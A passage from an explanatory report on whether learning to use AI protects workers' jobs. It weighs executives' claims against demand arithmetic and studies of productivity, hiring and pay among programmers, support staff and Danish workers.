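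The other division's manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. The paralegals also received training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and time to experiment. They used the tool 58% more than the first group, experimented with it 70% more, and began asking to attend strategy meetings with the lawyers. A comparison of only two divisions can't separate the effect of the manager's pitch from that of the extra time and training, and the divisions may have differed in ways nobody noticed. But the firm is unlikely to have happened to put its rigid paralegals in one division and its flexible ones in the other.

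Karunakaran and his colleagues also interviewed 184 employees at the law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. One hesitated to learn new skills because "whatever I learn today will be outdated by next month". This employee expected so much change that learning seemed pointless, which a manager could easily mistake for rigidity. A deadline at the end of the week wouldn't have helped.

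## Whether using AI protects a worker's job

The employee who expected new skills to be outdated within a month doubted that learning to use AI was worth the trouble. Chesky suggested that it is when he said that people with a growth mindset would manage. But his warning that rigid people won't survive doesn't by itself mean that people who adapt will be safe, because a company that dismisses everyone who refuses to use AI may later dismiss some who do use it.

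### Losing a job to someone who uses AI

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has popularised a blunter version. He told a conference in May 2025 that people wouldn't lose their jobs to an AI, but "to somebody who uses AI". Burleigh quotes Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, making nearly the same remark in 2024 about screenwriters and actors.

Huang's full remarks are less reassuring than the part Burleigh quotes. Just before that passage, he says "Some jobs will be lost, some jobs will be created", according to the official transcript, Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025). PC Gamer reports that he has also told interviewers some jobs will become obsolete. At a Stanford panel, he said only that "most people" will lose their job to somebody who uses AI, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI*.

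Huang's slogan combines two claims. The first is that workers who use AI outcompete those who don't. In an interview quoted by PC Gamer, he said that no programmer will be able to hold their own "typing by themselves". The second is that total demand for the work won't fall, so there will be enough jobs for everyone who keeps up. The slogan only implies the second claim, but Huang argued it openly in July 2025, when he said that AI wouldn't cause mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*.

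Workers who use AI can outcompete those who don't and still lose their jobs. Suppose ten workers each write 10 reports a week, and AI lets each of them write 15. If customers now want 20% more reports, or 120 a week, eight workers can write them all. The other two lose their jobs even though they use AI and demand has grown.

Using AI protects a worker's job better when few coworkers use it. If only five of the ten used it, the team could write 125 reports a week, barely more than customers want. The company would have about half a job too many, and would presumably cut it from someone who didn't use AI. Each worker therefore has a good reason to learn to use AI. But once all ten use it, the team can write 150 reports, and the company has to choose which two of its AI users to let go.

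### How much demand has to grow

The number of workers a company needs is total demand divided by what each worker can produce. The table shows how many workers a company that starts with ten would need.

| Output per worker | Demand unchanged | Demand up 20% | Demand up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 15% | 8.7 | 10.4 | 13 |
| Up 50% | 6.7 | 8 | 10 |
| Ten times as high | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Huang's optimism is plausible for small productivity gains, since many businesses grow by 15% within a few years, but it becomes less plausible as the tools improve. In Chesky's own example, one engineer with AI agents does work that once needed a team of 20, so demand for that work would have to grow twentyfold to keep all 20 engineers busy.

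Demand sometimes grows enough to outweigh a gain in efficiency. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects demand for legal, consulting and financial services to grow in this way as AI makes them cheaper. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this happens only if the lower price creates demand that didn't exist before.

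To keep the same number of jobs, customers roughly have to spend at least as much in total as they did before. If AI cuts the labour in each report by a third and the price falls by a third too, customers who buy 20% more reports will spend 20% less on them. At the old wage, that pays for eight workers for every ten before. Companies might well spend more on software if it were cheaper, because they have long lists of programs they want and can't afford. Demand for tax returns has less room to grow, because few people want more than one.

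*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found this difference among freelancers on an online labour platform soon after ChatGPT appeared. Translators got less work and earned less, while web developers got more work and earned more. Experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones. The paper suggests that improvements in AI help workers up to a certain point and hurt them after it. Even translators who used AI expertly were selling to customers who needed fewer translators, and web developers had no guarantee that their gains would last.

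### Novices gain most and get hired less

AI often helps beginners more than experts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, and they resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more, while the best workers gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

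New workers with the AI assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. This helps beginners do the job well, but it also makes them easier to replace, because the employer can train someone new in a third of the time.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, but with a worse outcome for the best workers. The experiment tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each support chat. The weakest workers improved most. The top fifth received lower customer ratings, and their customers more often came back with the same problem. These workers handle several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each one and answered more slowly. They were also more sceptical of the assistant than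 their colleagues and used it less. Their scepticism was justified in their case, but their employer could have mistaken this behaviour for rigidity.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that companies hired fewer beginners after buying GitHub Copilot, although companies might be expected to hire more if AI makes beginners much more productive. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to store their code. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and firms whose review came up sooner tended to buy Copilot sooner. The timing was unrelated to how well a firm was doing, so the economists could compare early and late firms almost as if they had assigned Copilot at random.

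A year after the review, firms that had adopted Copilot because of it were hiring about 39 technical workers a quarter instead of 55, or 29% fewer. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. The number of experienced software engineers hired held steady, but firms became pickier, and new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience.

The firms hired fewer people, but they didn't dismiss more or lose more to resignation. They usually bought AI licences for most of their technical staff, so hardly anyone there lost a job to a colleague who used AI. Experienced engineers could now finish much of the simple coding themselves, so graduates faced the same shortage of openings whether they had mastered Copilot or never tried it.

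Raymond and Dillon warn that some of these applicants may have found work at smaller employers, which their data wouldn't show. Their data also stop in June 2025, before the coding agents of 2026. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that its product reduces hiring isn't obviously good publicity for the company.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Workers who already have jobs are easier to follow in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to government records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including software development and marketing, and tracked their pay and hours until December 2024. If AI users had been taking work from non-users, the users' hours or pay should have risen relative to those of non-users.

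Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no effect on workers' earnings, and they rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who saved more than an hour a day. Nearly all users (98%) said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks for the same employer.

People who changed occupation were the exception. AI users were slightly more likely to do so, often moving into IT support or clerical work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But people often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI may explain only part of the faster growth.

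Two years after ChatGPT's release, the competition Huang described between AI users and non-users had not shown up in Danish pay. It may have since. Employers had less reason to care who used the chatbots of 2024, which answered questions and drafted text, than who uses agents that can finish a day's programming. Employers also usually adjust pay slowly.

### Why AI skills seem to pay more

In 2025 the accounting firm PwC reported that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than similar jobs that didn't. Such pay gaps are hard to interpret as rewards for using AI because the people who take it up were often doing better already. In Denmark, for example, AI users earned more than non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed.

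Suppose a company's most ambitious programmers earned $110,000 in 2022 and the others earned $100,000. By 2024 everyone has had a 5% raise, and only the ambitious ones use AI. A survey that year would find that AI users earn 10% more, even though AI hadn't raised anyone's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided mistaking such a gap for an effect of AI by checking whether it grew after people started using chatbots.

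Comparisons of companies have the same problem, as Revelio Labs' figures did. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people before it launched.

AI skills may still have value to a worker. An employer choosing between two otherwise equal applicants in late 2026 would probably prefer the one who can direct AI agents, but that preference is likely to raise pay by much less than 56%.

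### Productivity with AI agents

The case for learning AI depends partly on how much more its users produce, which has changed quickly. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. People still cite this result, but the trial tested tools that programmers have since replaced.

METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that with AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true gains are larger, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

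Programmers report much bigger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR's staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged AI's effect on their work in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value.

Microsoft has the best recent data from ordinary work. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in January. Engineers who started using them in the first full week completed about 24% more code changes over the next four months than the researchers would have expected without the agents. These engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% was in addition to any gain from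 those.

This wasn't a randomised trial, and engineers who try a new tool straight away may differ from those who wait. But the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the adopters were speeding up anyway. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents. As at Block, the number of code changes is only a rough measure of useful software.

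Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. The managers in this analysis had all completed at least two code changes in the four weeks before the rollout, so they were already the kind of manager Chesky wants. Agents seem to make it easier for them to keep contributing code between meetings.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study outside programming, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent made 50% more ads per worker. Their text was better and their images were about as good, but their ads resembled each other more. An agency whose staff all became that much more productive would need 50% more business to keep them all, as in the table, and might not find it if clients noticed that the ads looked alike.

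AI agents don't help everyone yet. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a two-day test at a company, in which robotics developers with an agent didn't finish more tasks, work faster or produce programs that worked better than developers without one. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason they saw no benefit on most tasks.

### If anyone can use the tools

Inexperience with AI matters less if workers can overcome it quickly, as Chesky expects they will once AI companies simplify their tools. Huang went further in 2025, calling AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history. He said anyone who didn't know how to program an AI could ask it how.

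This undermines the warning both men attach to it. If a tool takes a day to learn, early users have no lasting advantage, because somebody who has refused to touch it for three years can catch up in a day. Only people who kept refusing would be in trouble. Employers could identify them by waiting until the tools were easy and seeing who still refused, but Coinbase gave its engineers less than a week.

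Workers would hardly need a growth mindset either, since there would be so little to learn. And a skill doesn't protect anyone's job if everyone has it. Once all ten workers in the earlier example use AI equally well, the company has to use other grounds to choose which two leave, such as how well they know the customers.

But skill with AI seems to build up over time, at least with the tools of early 2026. Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations with Claude from a week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 after also accounting for country, purpose and choice of model. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain*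 (2026) that the effect grows with longer use.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users' higher success rate may not come from learning. Early users were often technical people who would have done well from the start, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving mostly successful users in the data. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded. Even if practice explains the whole difference, it adds only about four successes per hundred conversations. That is a useful advantage, but a newcomer who is otherwise good at the job could make up for it.

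By the second day, the code the robotics developers wrote with agents was closer to the other developers' code in quality and readability, but most of the gap in how well it worked remained.

Experience with one AI tool can also get in the way of adopting the next. At Microsoft, engineers who had used the older Copilot in their code editors were more likely to try the new command-line agent, but less likely to keep using it, than those who had never used Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the Copilot users had a familiar tool to go back to. An employer therefore can't assume that its most experienced AI users are its most adaptable workers.

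Whether engineers tried the agent depended more on their colleagues than on their seniority or years at the company. When more than a quarter of the people in an engineer's wider group were using the agent, the engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none were. Similar people often work together, so influence may not explain all of this difference. Still, the difference suggests that many people who seem reluctant are waiting to see whether the tool works for someone they know.

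Knowledge of the field probably keeps its value longer than skill with a particular tool. An engineer in Microsoft's survey thought agents were better suited to experienced developers, who can divide a job into parts and check the results, than to juniors who "don't know what they don't know". In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, those who used coding agents got more done but understood their code less well and had more trouble extending it. The agents also hid differences in the students' background skill. A student could look fully adapted to AI without learning what employers will need once everyone has the same agent.

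### What other executives expect

Executives who expect adaptable workers to thrive and those who expect heavy job losses mostly agree that people should use AI, but they disagree about whether there will be enough work for those who do. Huang and Slok are optimistic about demand. So is Chesky, at least for Airbnb, where he expects growth to make up for each job needing fewer people.

The best-known pessimist was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within a few years. He made no exception for eager young workers, who would lose out along with reluctant ones because AI would be doing the work of both.

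Amodei has since changed his emphasis. When he appeared with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, on the day Chesky's podcast came out, he talked about the Jevons paradox instead, according to Fortune (2026). His example was a job that AI automates by 90%. If people then spend all their time on the remaining tenth, each can produce ten times as much, which is the bottom row of the table. Demand would have to grow tenfold for all of them to keep their jobs. But AllMind's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* reports that he still thinks AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so new jobs may arrive well after the old ones have gone.

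Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has retreated further. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, noted that both men were preparing to take their companies public, when frightening forecasts are least welcome. Their milder forecasts gained some support in July, when McCrory argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported. However, a fall in hiring confined to young people in some occupations would barely change the unemployment rate.

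Others still expect fewer jobs. In February, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, agreed with Amodei's earlier view and expected Klarna's white-collar workforce to shrink by a third by 2030, according to Fortune.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "within the next 12 to 18 months", The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports. That puts his deadline between February and August 2027. If he is right, even project managers who embrace AI will soon have few tasks left to do themselves.
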